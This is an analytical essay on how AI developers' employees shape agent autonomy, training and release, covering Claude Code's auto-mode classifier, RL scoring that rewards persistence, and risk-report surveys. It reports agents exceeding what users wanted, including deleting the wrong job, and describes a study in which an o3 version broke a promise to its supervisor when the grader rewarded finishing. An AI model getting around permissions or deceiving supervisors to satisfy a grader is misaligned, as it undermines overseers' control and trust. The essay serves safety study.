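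Users had largely stopped deciding which actions to allow. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that they accepted 93% of permission prompts, and describes "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that the rate was 97% by August. A high rate doesn't prove carelessness, because most commands are harmless. But users rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented, so they were willing to say no when the question seemed worth considering.

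Anthropic also ran an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers did coding work without knowing which behavior it was measuring. Once in each session, a permission prompt showed a command that looked clearly dangerous but would do no harm if approved. The testers stopped 143 of these commands (13.6%), while the classifier blocked 937 (89%). Testers stopped about 17% when the command came early in a session, but about 5% after they had answered 50 or more prompts.

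The testers were not working on their own projects and had little to lose, so engineers protecting their own company's systems may do better than 13.6%. Low stakes are less likely to explain the drop over the session, because the stakes didn't change. But the people who click fastest may also be the ones who reach 50 prompts, which would exaggerate the effect of fatigue.

Anthropic tested an early version of the classifier on 52 real actions in which an agent had gone beyond what an employee wanted, and the classifier let 17% of them through, or about nine. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly treated the action as one the user had agreed to. In one incident that Anthropic logged, a user said "cancel my job", and the agent picked the job with the most similar name and tried to delete it. Anthropic conceded that auto mode is "arguably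 a regression" for someone who carefully reads every prompt, and it still advises people to review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves.

Auto mode is now the default for all use of Claude Code inside Anthropic. There it has stopped Claude from shutting down processes across roughly two thousand units of a computing cluster and blocked deletions that would have ended training jobs on hundreds of chips. Among business customers, auto mode users produce about 25% more pull requests, though busier teams may be more likely to adopt it.

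Auto mode lowers the rule's *v* without changing the model. The software around a model can therefore meet some of the demand for autonomy, and that part of the demand need not influence training. Whether the time saved exposes other people to more errors depends on how carefully the user had been reading the approval prompts. A classifier that catches most dangerous commands reduces the errors that reach colleagues if the user was clicking "yes" without reading, but if the user read every prompt, it saves time and may let more errors through.

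People also replace some of the supervision they give up. Anthropic's study of autonomy in practice found that, across all Claude Code users, newcomers approved every action automatically in about 20% of sessions, and users with 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. But the experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for newcomers. They seem to have moved from approving each step to watching and stepping in, though harder tasks could also account for some of the extra interruptions.

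### Whether better collaborators would be enough

Someone who complains about supervising agents may want agents that explain their work more clearly, ask better questions, or produce code that takes less time to review, rather than more autonomous ones. Some of the interviews support this reading. An engineer in the 2026 study compared agents to children who sound as alarmed about wanting a juice box opened as they would about a cut finger. The engineer objected to having no way to tell which questions were urgent, not to the questions themselves. Hochstein connects this complaint to an argument in older research on automation that a machine needs some model of what its human partner is doing to work well with them.

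The 2025 interviews contain similar complaints. The engineer with the cold start problem wanted an agent that knew the team's code. When people lost time with Claude, it was often because its code was hard to understand. One engineer used Claude only in ways that let them fully understand what it was doing, so a more independent agent would have been little use to them.

In practice, however, better collaboration and greater autonomy are hard to separate. If clearer reports halve the time needed for checking, the engineer in the example can handle 5.9 tasks a day instead of 4.3, the same gain that a more independent agent would bring. If the engineer uses the saved time to start more agents, each one gets less attention. Anthropic's staff have responded to overload partly by building an agent that sorts other agents' requests and by having agents review one another's output.

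The Claude Code team also aims to minimize human review time without increasing incidents or the number of changes it has to undo (Wang, 2026, *How the Claude Code team does code review*). According to *Claude Reviewing Claude* (paddo, 2026), agents check every change for bugs, and a classifier sets the number of human approvals required based on risk, with some changes requiring none. From June to September, the number of merged changes more than doubled, and the share the team had to undo fell by more than 40%.

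This is meant to make sure that the time saved comes from reliability and not from skipped checks. The evidence is encouraging but incomplete, because a team undoes only the changes it knows are faulty. The number of changes also matters. If the team made twice as many changes and the share it undid fell by 40%, it would still undo about 20% more changes than before.

Paddo mainly objects that Claude both writes and reviews the code, so it may miss the same things in review that it missed when writing. In 51 cases in paddo's logs, a different model reviewed a change that Claude had already passed, and it found a serious bug in 29. These are one developer's records, and the second model may have seen mostly the riskier changes, but a rate above half is difficult to attribute to chance.

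Human reviewers are also losing the familiarity with the code that lets them work faster. According to InfoQ's *Anthropic Says Nobody Needs a Mental Model of Claude Code* (2026), Claude writes roughly 90% of Claude Code, and the team says that nobody keeps a complete mental model of the codebase. Some of the interviewees feared something close to this in 2025. A reviewer who doesn't know the surrounding code depends more on the agent's description of what it did, and a clearer description helps only if it is accurate. The pressure on review extends beyond Anthropic. *Claude Ship Takes Aim at the Code Review Bottleneck* (Smith, 2026) describes a set of reviewing agents that Anthropic began offering to customers in November.

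The interviews and the usage data therefore support a narrower version of premise 2. People want to stop answering routine questions about how to carry out a task, but they are less willing to give up deciding what it should achieve. The staff interviewed in 2025 kept design for themselves, and users reject plans far more often than individual commands. In the Claude Code sessions that Anthropic analyzed in June 2026, people made about 70% of the decisions about what to do but only 20% of the decisions about how to do it. An agent that suited them would ask about plans but not about commands. If a company judged its agents only by how rarely they interrupt, it would favor one that asks about neither.

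## How employees' needs can reach training

A complaint about an agent changes a model only if someone turns it into something training can use, such as a scored exercise or an example to imitate. Premise 3 is that employees' wish for agents that need less supervision is turned into such training material. This could happen through reports of failures, tasks from the company's own work, recordings of employees at their computers, researchers' choice of projects, or management's goals.

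Companies or named employees have stated parts of this process on the record (documented). Other parts come from journalists citing unnamed sources or leaked memos (reported). The rest is inferred from the evidence and has not been stated by anyone involved (inferred), including the most important step, in which a complaint leads to a change in what training rewards.

### From a complaint to a test

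Cat Wu, who works on Claude Code at Anthropic, said in a public conversation that users dislike it when the agent says it has finished two of five parts and asks whether to continue (*A Fireside Chat with Cat and Thariq from the Claude Code team*, transcribed by Willison, 2026). Her team ranks such complaints and writes a "behavioral eval" for each, which tests how the agent acts rather than whether its code works. If a faulty change gets past the automatic code reviewer and causes an incident, the team also adds it to the tests for later versions of the reviewer.

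For the complaint about stopping, the path to a changed model would look like this:

| Step | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Users complain that the agent stops too often | Documented |
| The product team writes a test that reproduces the behavior | Documented |
| Someone decides to change the model and not just the software around it | Inferred |
| Trainers build exercises in which needless stopping lowers the score | Inferred |
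| The team runs its tests on the next model before switching to it | Documented |

In the same conversation, Thariq Shihipar, also of the Claude Code team, said of prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in text the agent reads, that "we also RL against this stuff". So at least one of the product team's concerns does reach reinforcement learning. Wu said that when a request is vague, "we teach Claude to make good assumptions", and that Anthropic's researchers are aiming at ever longer tasks. An agent that fills gaps with assumptions has less reason to ask questions, so Wu came close to saying that Anthropic trains for autonomy. But Wu did not say that employees' complaints were the reason, and urged an audience of outside developers to voice their own complaints loudly.

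Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has confirmed in general terms that employees' needs can influence Claude's training. In an interview, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel suggested that a developer at Anthropic might wish Claude were better at something, and the company would then build that into the next model. Amodei called this "one version of it" and then described ordinary product improvement, in which staff use Claude Code daily and report back quickly. He added that internal feedback mattered more in the early days, because millions of outside users now provide feedback too.

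### Changing the software or the model

Many complaints probably never reach training because it is easier to change the system prompt, the standing instructions that the harness gives the model before the user's request. A new line telling the agent to finish all the parts before reporting back might take an afternoon to write and test. It would affect only that product, whereas a change in training would affect the model everywhere customers use it.

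Wu described one fix of this kind. The system prompt had told Claude Code to always verify changes to a user interface, which makes little sense for a quick edit to a few words. The team softened the instruction without changing the model.

The team has also cut the system prompt by 80% for Anthropic's newest models, while older ones keep the full text. Long lists of examples and prohibitions had begun to make the new models' work worse. Judgment that the prompt used to supply now comes from the model, so training has evidently changed something that users notice, though this doesn't show that employees asked for the change.

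Users who receive a new model and a new prompt on the same day cannot tell which of them made the agent quieter. A tester could separate the two effects by running the old and new models in the same harness, then running one model in both the old and new harnesses.

Agent software can also shape the model that runs in it. OpenAI documented fitting a model to its own agent software when it described GPT-5-Codex as "purpose-built" for its Codex products and recommended the model only for coding in Codex or similar environments. If employees' habits had already shaped that software, the model may have picked up some of them indirectly, but that is inference.

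### Tests and exercises from internal work

A company can also train on its engineers' tasks without waiting for a complaint. For example, it can take a bug that an engineer fixed last year, restore the code to its state before the fix, give the agent the original bug report, and check the agent's work with the tests that came with the engineer's fix. The company can use this task just to evaluate the model, or it can use the test results to update the model through RL.

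OpenAI has documented such tests. The system card for GPT-5.2-Codex, a safety report that accompanies the model, lists four evaluations of AI self-improvement. Two of them, MLE-bench and PaperBench, are public benchmarks. The other two are "OpenAI PRs", which seems to refer to the company's own pull requests, and "OpenAI-Proof Q&A". Their inclusion in a safety report suggests that they are meant to detect a dangerous capability, and training on them would make their results unreliable. But OpenAI is also trying to build models that can do AI research, so a rising score is a sign of progress as well as a warning. One can only infer whether the company turns other internal tasks into training exercises.

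AI developers have a growing reason to use private tests, because public ones become less reliable over time. OpenAI audited 138 tasks that GPT-5.2 kept failing in SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real programming problems. According to Whale Alert's *OpenAI audit says popular SWE-bench Verified benchmark is ‘contaminated’ by broken tests* (2026), 59.4% of those tasks were flawed. Some required function names that the instructions never mentioned. Models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google also reproduced exact fixes, a sign that the answers had leaked into their training data. OpenAI now plans to use privately written tests. A company's own code is a convenient source of these, since most of it has never been on the public web, but outside contractors could also write them.

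Google offers the clearest reported case of training models for a company's own engineers. Android Authority, citing The Information, says that Google DeepMind formed a "strike team" for coding models in 2026 under Sebastian Borgeaud, who had previously led pretraining there, and that Google's co-founder Sergey Brin was involved. Capital Brief's *Google launches strike team to improve AI coding models* adds that Google is putting more emphasis on models that write code for internal use, which requires training them on Google's code. That code differs greatly from the public code that general coding agents learn from. The Decoder notes that Google cannot release the resulting models, though they might help it build better public ones. TechRadar reports that Google is putting less emphasis on tools for programmers outside the company. These articles all rely on The Information's reporting,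 so their agreement does not make the claim more certain.

If the report is right, employees' needs have influenced what a frontier developer trains. But the trait it describes is familiarity with Google's code. That would reduce the time needed to explain a task to the agent (the "cold start problem"), but it wouldn't necessarily make the agent less likely to stop and ask.

Internal use at Google is also a poor guide to what its engineers want, because the company ranks teams by how much they use its coding tool, Jetski.

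### Recorded employee work

In April 2026 Meta was installing software on its US employees' work computers to record mouse movements, clicks, keystrokes and some screenshots, according to a Reuters report summarized by Fortune (2026). The recordings covered a set list of work applications and websites. Meta's models had trouble with basic operations such as using dropdown menus and keyboard shortcuts, and the recordings would provide examples of people doing these things. eWeek's *Meta to Track Employee Keystrokes, Mouse Movements for AI Training* quotes an internal memo that told staff they could improve the models "simply by doing their daily work".

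The details come from leaked memos, but a Meta spokesperson confirmed the purpose, saying that the data was used only to train AI, not for surveillance or performance reviews (heise online, *Meta records employee mouse movements and keystrokes for AI training*). The plan to train on recorded work is therefore documented, but its effect on any finished model is unknown.

This channel can work even if no engineer complains. A recording pairs what was on an employee's screen with what the employee did next, and a model can learn to predict the action from the screen. The model learns the employees' habits whether or not the employees would want an agent to have them. Meta may have chosen its employees simply because it could record them, not because it put their needs first.

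Employees' wishes could enter training more directly if a company recorded people supervising agents. Every correction marks an action that someone did not want, and a model trained to avoid such actions would need fewer corrections. This is inference, but such training would suit the future that Meta's chief technology officer, Andrew Bosworth, described to staff, in which agents "primarily do the work" while employees direct and review it, according to Platformer's *The week that Meta employees became training data*.

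OpenAI's public description of its training data doesn't make clear whether the data include researchers' everyday sessions with an agent. The company says the data for its o3 and o4-mini models include information that "our users or human trainers and researchers provide or generate". This could refer to those sessions or to examples that researchers wrote for training. Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report* gave the company a score of 0 for disclosing how it acquires data.

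### Researchers who build what they need

Employees' needs reach training most directly when the employees themselves train models. A researcher who loses a day to a crashed training run can try an agent on the problem, see where it fails, and build training tasks around that failure. This route would also leave the least evidence, because nobody has to file a report.

Anthropic first built Claude Code to meet its own staff's needs. Amodei told Patel that around the beginning of 2025 the models seemed good enough to speed up an AI company's own research, if people had an interface for using them. He encouraged staff to experiment, the tool spread quickly inside the company, and Anthropic then decided to sell it. This history documents how staff needs shaped the harness, not the models, which could already code.

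OpenAI gives a reason to expect researchers' priorities to keep changing. As agents take over some tasks, the ones that are hardest to automate take up a larger share of people's time and become the new bottlenecks. Suppose a researcher spends 40 hours on a project: 18 writing code, 12 watching training runs and 10 deciding what to try. If agents cut the coding to 2 hours, the project takes 24 hours, and watching runs takes up half of that time instead of 30%. The researcher then has the most to gain from an agent that can watch a run alone, and may choose the next project accordingly.

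That would fit the growth in run monitoring that OpenAI reported for 2026, but researchers may simply have been using a better model for more things. OpenAI also expects computing power to become more important as other bottlenecks shrink. If so, researchers might prefer to work on experiments that need less computing power rather than on agents that save them time.

In February 2026, OpenAI said its model GPT-5.3-Codex had been "instrumental in creating itself". PCMag's *OpenAI's Newest GPT Model Helped to Build Itself* quotes the company as saying that the Codex team used early versions to debug the model's training, manage its deployment and diagnose test results. Ars Technica's *With GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI pitches Codex for more than just writing code* (2026) calls the headline "Codex built itself" an overstatement, because other software companies were already using agents for similar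 tasks.

Even if an agent did most of the work on its successor, that would be little evidence for premise 3. An agent that fixes a broken training run helps the run finish sooner but doesn't change the exercises or scores that people wrote for it. The episode would support premise 3 if the Codex team had noticed what annoyed them in the early versions and trained it away. OpenAI says early versions helped analyze the quality of interactions, which may have involved something like this, but it has not said what training changed as a result.

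### The automated-researcher goals

According to eWeek, Altman announced in October 2025 that OpenAI had set deadlines of September 2026 for the research intern and March 2028 for the automated researcher. By March 2026 the automated researcher was the company's "North Star" for the next few years. Heaven (2026) reports in *OpenAI is throwing everything into building a fully automated researcher* that the goal brings together OpenAI's work on reasoning models, agents and interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, envisions "a whole research lab in a data center", with systems that can work indefinitely and coherently.

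OpenAI judged by its own measurements that it had met the first deadline, and said in September 2026 that it was making strong progress toward the second. Its definition of an intern is loose, since an agent that works "under human direction" can qualify even if people often step in, as they did in more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks. The 2028 system is also supposed to work under human supervision, but people cannot supervise a lab that runs indefinitely by answering its questions all day.

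Unlike the complaints and recordings, these goals explicitly include long independent work. Documents show that OpenAI has adopted them, but the account of how they reach training is partly inference. A company with such a deadline will presumably give computing power to the teams working toward it, and those teams will build exercises that resemble research.

A company's goal can also differ from what its staff would choose. Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* that, when OpenAI published its progress report, Pachocki called for AI companies to slow down voluntarily and for mandatory safety rules. In the report, OpenAI says it does not yet know how to reach full recursive self-improvement safely. Google DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, also expects automated researchers. Chan and colleagues cite his 2025 prediction that one was "a few years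 away", but a forecast commits the company to less than a deadline does.

### Why rewarding finished tasks can teach persistence

Someone has to decide how to score each training task, however it got there. The easiest rule for programming tasks is to give 1 if the tests pass at the end and 0 otherwise. This rule rewards skill, but it can also reward a model for refusing to stop.

In a simple form of RL, the training procedure raises or lowers the probability of every action in an attempt in proportion to *R* − *b*, where *R* is the attempt's reward and *b* is the average reward. Suppose a model tries an exercise 100 times and always finds that it lacks permission to edit a file. In 40 attempts it stops and reports the problem. Nobody is there to answer, the tests fail, and each of these attempts earns 0. In the other 60 it keeps trying, and the tests pass in half of them.

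The average reward is 0.3, so the 30 successes each count +0.7 and the other 70 attempts count −0.3. The 60 attempts in which the model kept going average +0.2, compared with −0.3 for stopping. Training therefore makes stopping rarer, although nobody decided that stopping was wrong. Every success gets the same +0.7, whether the model used a legitimate alternative or found a way around the permission.

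The company can change this by scoring the exercises differently. Since continuing scores 0.5 on average, an exercise that gave more than 0.5 for a clear report of the problem would make stopping more common. The exercise could also include a simulated user who answers questions, or subtract points for getting around a restriction. Exercises built from past work are prone to favoring continuing over stopping, because the company's records contain the tests but not an engineer who can answer questions. Persistence may then be a by-product of convenient scoring, and employees who complain about interruptions would have little reason to object to it.

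### Evidence from a reward-seeking study

An experiment on OpenAI's o3 provides indirect evidence that scoring can shape behavior in ways developers do not intend. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), by researchers at OpenAI and the AI safety organization Apollo Research, calls a model reward-seeking to the degree that its behavior depends on what it believes its grader rewards. The grader is the automated process that scores the model's outputs. A reward-seeking model is hard to recognize because it behaves just like a model that follows the developers' intentions as long as the grader rewards what they want.

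The researchers therefore set the grader and the developers against each other. They trained two copies of the same model on thousands of artificial documents, such as news articles and internal memos. In one copy's documents, the grader prefers double quotation marks in code and OpenAI's leadership prefers single ones. The other copy's documents say the opposite. They describe only what each side wants and never how a model behaves, so the copies have no behavior to imitate. If *D* is the share of programs with double quotation marks, the basic measure is

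*D*(grader wants double, leadership single) − *D*(grader wants single, leadership double)

A positive result means that the model sides with the grader. The documents must describe the two sides as having opposing preferences, because when they described only one side's preference, models tended to infer that the other side shared it.

The team applied this to four versions of o3 saved during one RL run for capabilities, with no safety training. They varied three features of coding style, and also tested what users preferred and, as a control, what an invented EU law required. Across 14 coding evaluations, later versions sided more with the grader. When the documents set two other parties against each other, such as users and leadership, the results changed little from version to version, so it is less likely that the later versions were simply better at absorbing documents.

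Another test involved honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, and could then finish the task only by breaking the promise.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise: grader rewards finishing | Broke the promise: grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in the run | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in the run | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

In each case, according to the documents, OpenAI's leadership wanted the opposite of what the grader rewarded. Telling the model that the grader rewards finished tasks changed little, since the 87% is close to the late version's rate before it saw any documents. The broken promises nearly disappeared when the model was told that the grader rewards honesty. One reading is that the late version already acted as if finishing was what counted.

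The study covers a single training run and mostly short tasks, and the increase was smaller and less certain in the evaluation with real-world programming exercises. The saved versions also lacked the safety training that OpenAI gives its products. The study does not report who designed the exercises, so it cannot show that employees' wishes shaped them. It supports the narrower point that RL can make a model more responsive to the grader's standard than to its developers' stated wishes. Employees who want an agent to ask about plans but not about commands would need a score that treats the two kinds of question differently.

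### Rival causes

Besides employees' needs and a planned strategy, customer revenue and public benchmarks could lead a company to train a model that asks fewer questions. Many benchmarks have nobody to answer questions, so a model that asks one may fail. A drop in questions would fit all four causes, so telling them apart requires more specific predictions.

| Main cause | What it predicts that the others do not |
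|---|---|
| Employees' needs | Early gains on internal code and tools; targets that follow whatever takes up most staff time |
| Customer revenue | Gains in work that customers pay for and AI researchers rarely do; little effort on models the company cannot sell |
| Public benchmarks | Gains that shrink on unfamiliar tests; new targets when a benchmark goes out of use |
| A planned strategy | Targets set years ahead, and kept even when neither staff nor customers are asking for them |

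There is a strong case that customers' needs drive this training. Fast Company Middle East quotes Alexander Embiricos, the product manager for Codex, as saying that the team focused on professional software engineers and on "a powerful agent that can do tasks independently". OpenAI also reported that people preferred the mobile websites GPT-5-Codex made, and making such websites is of little use in training language models. Strategy is partly a cause as well, since Amodei has explained Anthropic's focus on business customers and coding as a deliberate choice that fits the company's values, according to Moconomy's *Inside the Mind of Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* (2026). Amodei also told Patel that Anthropic's staff were "in some ways at least representative" of outside users. Where that is true, training for one group serves the other, and the influence of employees' needs cannot be separated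 from that of customers' needs.

Benchmarks also have some influence on training. In OpenAI's audit, models that scored about 70% on SWE-bench Verified scored only about 23% on the public part of a newer test, SWE-bench Pro. Leaked answers may explain some of the drop, but the newer test also draws on more varied code and may be harder. Benchmarks are unlikely to be the only influence. Sequoia Capital's *OpenAI Codex Team* describes how the Codex team deliberately trained its first agent beyond competitive programming to meet the needs of real engineering.

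OpenAI's deadlines are the best evidence for a planned strategy. The company set them before it had an agent that could do the work, and it has kept the 2028 date even though its chief scientist hopes the industry will slow down.

Google's internal models are the hardest case for the rival explanations, since customers cannot buy them and a public benchmark would not reward knowledge of private code. Yet a conviction within Google DeepMind that Anthropic's tools were better reportedly prompted the effort. heise online's *Google forms "Strike Team" to improve its coding AI models* adds that Brin regards better coding as a step toward AI that can develop itself. Market competition also continued to matter. By August, Google had delayed its new flagship Gemini model by two months because the model trailed competitors in areas such as coding, people familiar with the matter told Reuters. Google's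 engineers may well get an agent that knows their code, but Google had its own reasons for wanting one.

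## How employees' use affects what is released

Premise 4 concerns cases where employees' experience affects which models and features a company releases for sale, and when. A company can instead train a coding model for its own engineers and never sell it, as Google reportedly plans to do.

"Release" can mean letting staff use a model, letting outsiders use it, or shipping a feature that lets the agent act with less supervision. A company can make these decisions months apart, and it can ship a feature like Claude Code's auto mode without a new model.

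| Decision | Who bears the cost of mistakes | What employees' use can contribute |
|---|---|---|
| Let staff use the model | The company, and anyone its agents can reach | Very little, apart from a small trial or experience with earlier versions |
| Let outsiders use it | Customers and the people their agents affect | Weeks or months of work with the same model |
| Ship a feature that reduces supervision | Everyone who turns it on, and the people their agents affect | Records of what agents did when nobody was watching closely |

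Employees get access to a model when the company knows least about it. Their use then produces much of the evidence for deciding whether to sell it and how closely people must watch it.

### How Claude Code became a product

Boris Cherny, who built Claude Code, joined Anthropic in September 2024. He told the journalist Casey Newton that on the tiny Labs team, one person built Claude Code and two others built the desktop app. Many of its ideas were strange, and nobody knew whether they would work. According to *Boris Cherny on Claude Code*, the tool started as a one-month prototype. It ran in a terminal, a text window for typing commands, because that was the fastest thing for one person to build. Cherny's first internal post about it got two likes.

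Cherny gave the prototype to teammates after two days, and by the next morning one of them was coding with it. Anthropic later opened it to all its engineers and researchers. In an interview reprinted as *Claude Code*, Cat Wu recalls that soon "everyone was using it every day" and that the chart of daily users climbed steeply for days. The team concluded that people outside the company should have it too. By Cherny's account, Amodei looked at that chart during the launch review in late 2024 and asked whether Cherny was forcing engineers to use the tool. Cherny replied that they had been telling each other about it.

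Anthropic had no marketing plan, formal launch strategy or initial sales effort for Claude Code, according to Station F's *I have not written a single line of code since November*. The company took employees' daily reliance on the tool as the signal to release it. Their use also determined how much the company invested in it. Wu says the original team of three grew because Anthropic's researchers were using the tool and it was "our one lever to make them really productive". Anthropic therefore had a reason to improve Claude Code even if nobody ever paid for it.

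Employees' enthusiasm for Claude Code was also a possible reason to keep it private. The Pragmatic Engineer mentions, in its introduction to an interview with Cherny, an internal debate over whether to release the tool at all. A likely argument against release is that competitors' researchers would get the same tool. Anthropic decided to sell it, so in this case employees' enthusiasm and the company's commercial interest outweighed any wish to keep the advantage.

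This history is good evidence for premise 4, with two reservations. First, the people telling it built the product and were explaining its success, and such accounts tend to leave out discussions of revenue. Second, a market already existed. Latent Space's *Claude Code* places the tool among several command-line agents that appeared after the early success of one called Aider, and describes other AI coding products earning tens of millions of dollars within months. So Anthropic might well have launched a coding agent in 2025 regardless of what its engineers thought.

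Employees' use probably had more effect on the timing. Adoption outside the company was slow after the February 2025 preview and first rose sharply in May, when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4. If Anthropic had waited for outsiders to show the enthusiasm its engineers showed in 2024, it might have launched several months later. However, the engineers could get help in person from the tool's creator, so their faster adoption doesn't prove that they wanted something different from what outsiders wanted.

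Anthropic has since described a similar sequence outside the company. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic planned to test general-use products with technical customers through Claude Code before extending them to wider audiences. Office workers who use these products may therefore get a way of working that suited first Anthropic's engineers and then other programmers.

### Claude Tag and Mythos Preview

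Anthropic's product team also used another product, Claude Tag, before its launch. This is weaker evidence for premise 4 than the spread of Claude Code, because product teams normally try out products before launching them. Claude Code became popular with people who had no responsibility for it, and their use of it helped persuade the company to sell it.

Anthropic employees had early access to a new model, not just a new tool, with Claude Mythos Preview, which the company announced on April 7, 2026. Their experience also became part of the safety case. The system card included sections on internal survey results and on the model's shortcomings compared with Anthropic's own researchers.

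The company needed this evidence because its automatic tests had become too easy. *RSP Evaluations*, a summary of the system card, reports that Mythos Preview beat the best human performance on every automated research task. One task was to speed up a kernel, a small program that does heavy arithmetic on a chip. The model's fastest kernel ran 399 times faster than the starting code, compared with 190 times for Opus 4.6 and 252 for the older Opus 4.5. Once a model outperforms people on every test, a higher score can't show whether it could do a researcher's job.

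Anthropic concluded that Mythos Preview could not yet substitute for its research staff, especially senior researchers, but it was less confident of this than it had been for any earlier model. It attributed the model's unusually large improvement to advances by human researchers, not to AI speeding up the research.

### Usefulness as a measure of risk

Employees' opinions enter the safety case because one of the dangers AI companies assess is AI that automates AI research, which could make progress outrun people's ability to keep it safe. Anthropic covers this risk in its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP). A safety framework is a developer's published policy stating which capabilities or risks trigger which safeguards. The more a model helps the people who build models, the more of this risk it poses, so an engineer's report that Claude did a week's work in an afternoon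 is evidence of both usefulness and risk.

Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that the version of the policy in effect since July 2026 sets a threshold with two conditions. Anthropic must observe or expect its models' capabilities to be improving at least twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much. The increase must also plausibly come from AI automating the research, so a doubling that came entirely from buying more chips would not count.

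Anthropic treats the threshold as an early warning. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's commentary *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), the company most fears that automated research will compound until progress within a year is equivalent to scaling up 1,000 to 10 billion times. By the time models reach the threshold, Anthropic plans to have much stronger security, AI-assisted analysis of logs from all critical development work, systematic alignment assessments and better internal testing of its safeguards. None of these measures would by itself take a model away from staff. But if the company declared the threshold crossed before finishing them, it would be admitting that it had fallen behind its own plan. Mowshowitz judges that it was not close to finishing them in August.

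### The February survey

The February edition of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research. The main evidence was a survey of 16 employees. Its most important question was whether, with modest improvements to the software around it, the model could replace an entry-level Anthropic researcher within three months.

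METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* identifies several problems with this survey, including that the lowest answer was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". Someone who put the chance at 1% had to choose the same answer as someone who put it at 45%. If all 16 employees had put the chance at 30%, which is not very low, Anthropic could still have reported that none of them believed the model met the threshold.

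Five of the 16 initially gave a higher answer. Anthropic contacted them and concluded that they had been considering an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. METR saw summaries of these exchanges and had no reason to think Anthropic had applied strong pressure. Even so, following up on only one kind of answer biases the result. Suppose four people misread the question, two answering too high and two too low. Following up only on the high answers corrects two mistakes and leaves the two that make the model look less capable.

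One of the five never answered the question directly. METR objected in its original review that Anthropic had counted this missing answer as a "no", and expected the company to correct the report.

Respondents could also tell from the survey's wording what was at stake. The title referred to ASL-4, a stricter level of safeguards, and the opening line described the survey as a main input for ruling that level in or out. The key question appeared under a label about capabilities "we don't expect to see" in the next three months. METR considered each of these problems minor, but they all pushed in the same direction.

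METR's more basic objection to the argument was that progress could accelerate enormously even if a model did not fully replace the researchers. The model might run every experiment and write all the code while people still chose the direction of the research. Showing that full automation was far away therefore did not show that the risk was very low.

METR nevertheless agreed with Anthropic's conclusion, because its own tests of Opus 4.6 had found limits and months of public use had produced no credible reports of the model automating a dangerous field of research. Customers' experience supported the safety claim better than the employees' answers did, but a company doesn't yet have that kind of evidence when it decides whether to release a model.

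The review also came late. METR began it on March 6 and sent Anthropic the two versions on April 27, 20 days after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. METR explicitly excluded that model from its conclusions.

### The August report and METR's reply

Anthropic publishes a *Risk Report* every three to six months, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026). The August 2026 edition assesses models the company had by July 15, including Model 2, an internal model somewhat more capable than Claude Mythos 5.

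This time the company had CoBench, a test that depended less on employees' opinions. It consists of problems that came up inside Anthropic and that its staff had already solved. A model's score is the share of problems whose root cause it finds. Anthropic estimates that a model able to fully substitute for its research staff would score 85%.

| Model | CoBench score |
|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 54.8% |
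| Mythos 5 | 50.3% |
| Model 2 | 62.8% |

Anthropic removed the problems that Mythos Preview already solved reliably, which lowers that model's score in particular, so its eight-point gap with Model 2 may exaggerate the improvement. Finding the cause of a known bug is also only part of a researcher's job. But an old bug has a definite cause, so the result depends less on how the company words a question.

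Mowshowitz notes that by then many engineers had also changed their view, and now thought AI might fully replace junior staff within several months. The errors they described seemed to Mowshowitz no worse than those expected of a junior employee.

In the public version of the report, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, though "not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version, which METR read. The company's central estimate in that version was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated that one of the leading indicators in the private report implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

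The difference matters because the company's obligations change at exactly two. Suppose the best overall estimate were 1.97, with normally distributed errors and a standard deviation of 0.3. The chance that the true figure exceeded two would then be about 46%. Anthropic's belief that its estimate was too high would reduce that chance, but probably not enough to justify a flat "not yet".

In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) accepted that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the early warning threshold, which is meant to be reached before the danger arrives. Around the same time, Anthropic said in its stock-market filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, concluded from METR's separate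 assessment of Anthropic's acceleration that the company had already met it.

METR published its review 113 days after July 15. Anthropic's employees could have been working with the models throughout that time, whether or not the models had crossed the threshold.

### Employees as witnesses

AI researchers who use a model can best judge how useful it is to people in their field, but they also have a stake in the answer. If they report that it could replace a colleague, the company may have to add safeguards that slow their work, or log and analyze more of what they do. Those who own shares in Anthropic, which has since gone public, may also lose money if a release is late. Few people like to tell their employer that a machine could do their job.

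Some employees may instead overstate a model's abilities, because they are proud of it or because they are worried about AI and want the stricter safeguards. Five of the 16 people in the February survey initially gave answers that would have made Anthropic's case harder to argue, even though the survey's purpose was written on the questionnaire. The bias in any particular survey is therefore hard to predict.

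Employees' answers can depend as much on the setting in which a company asks as on who is answering. In informal Slack polls in October 2026, Anthropic's staff voted with emoji and estimated on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR treated the result as very loose evidence. It isn't directly comparable with the February survey, which concerned an older model and asked about replacing people rather than speeding them up. But a company could measure the effect of the setting by asking two randomly chosen groups of employees the same question and telling only one group that the answers would help decide on new safeguards.

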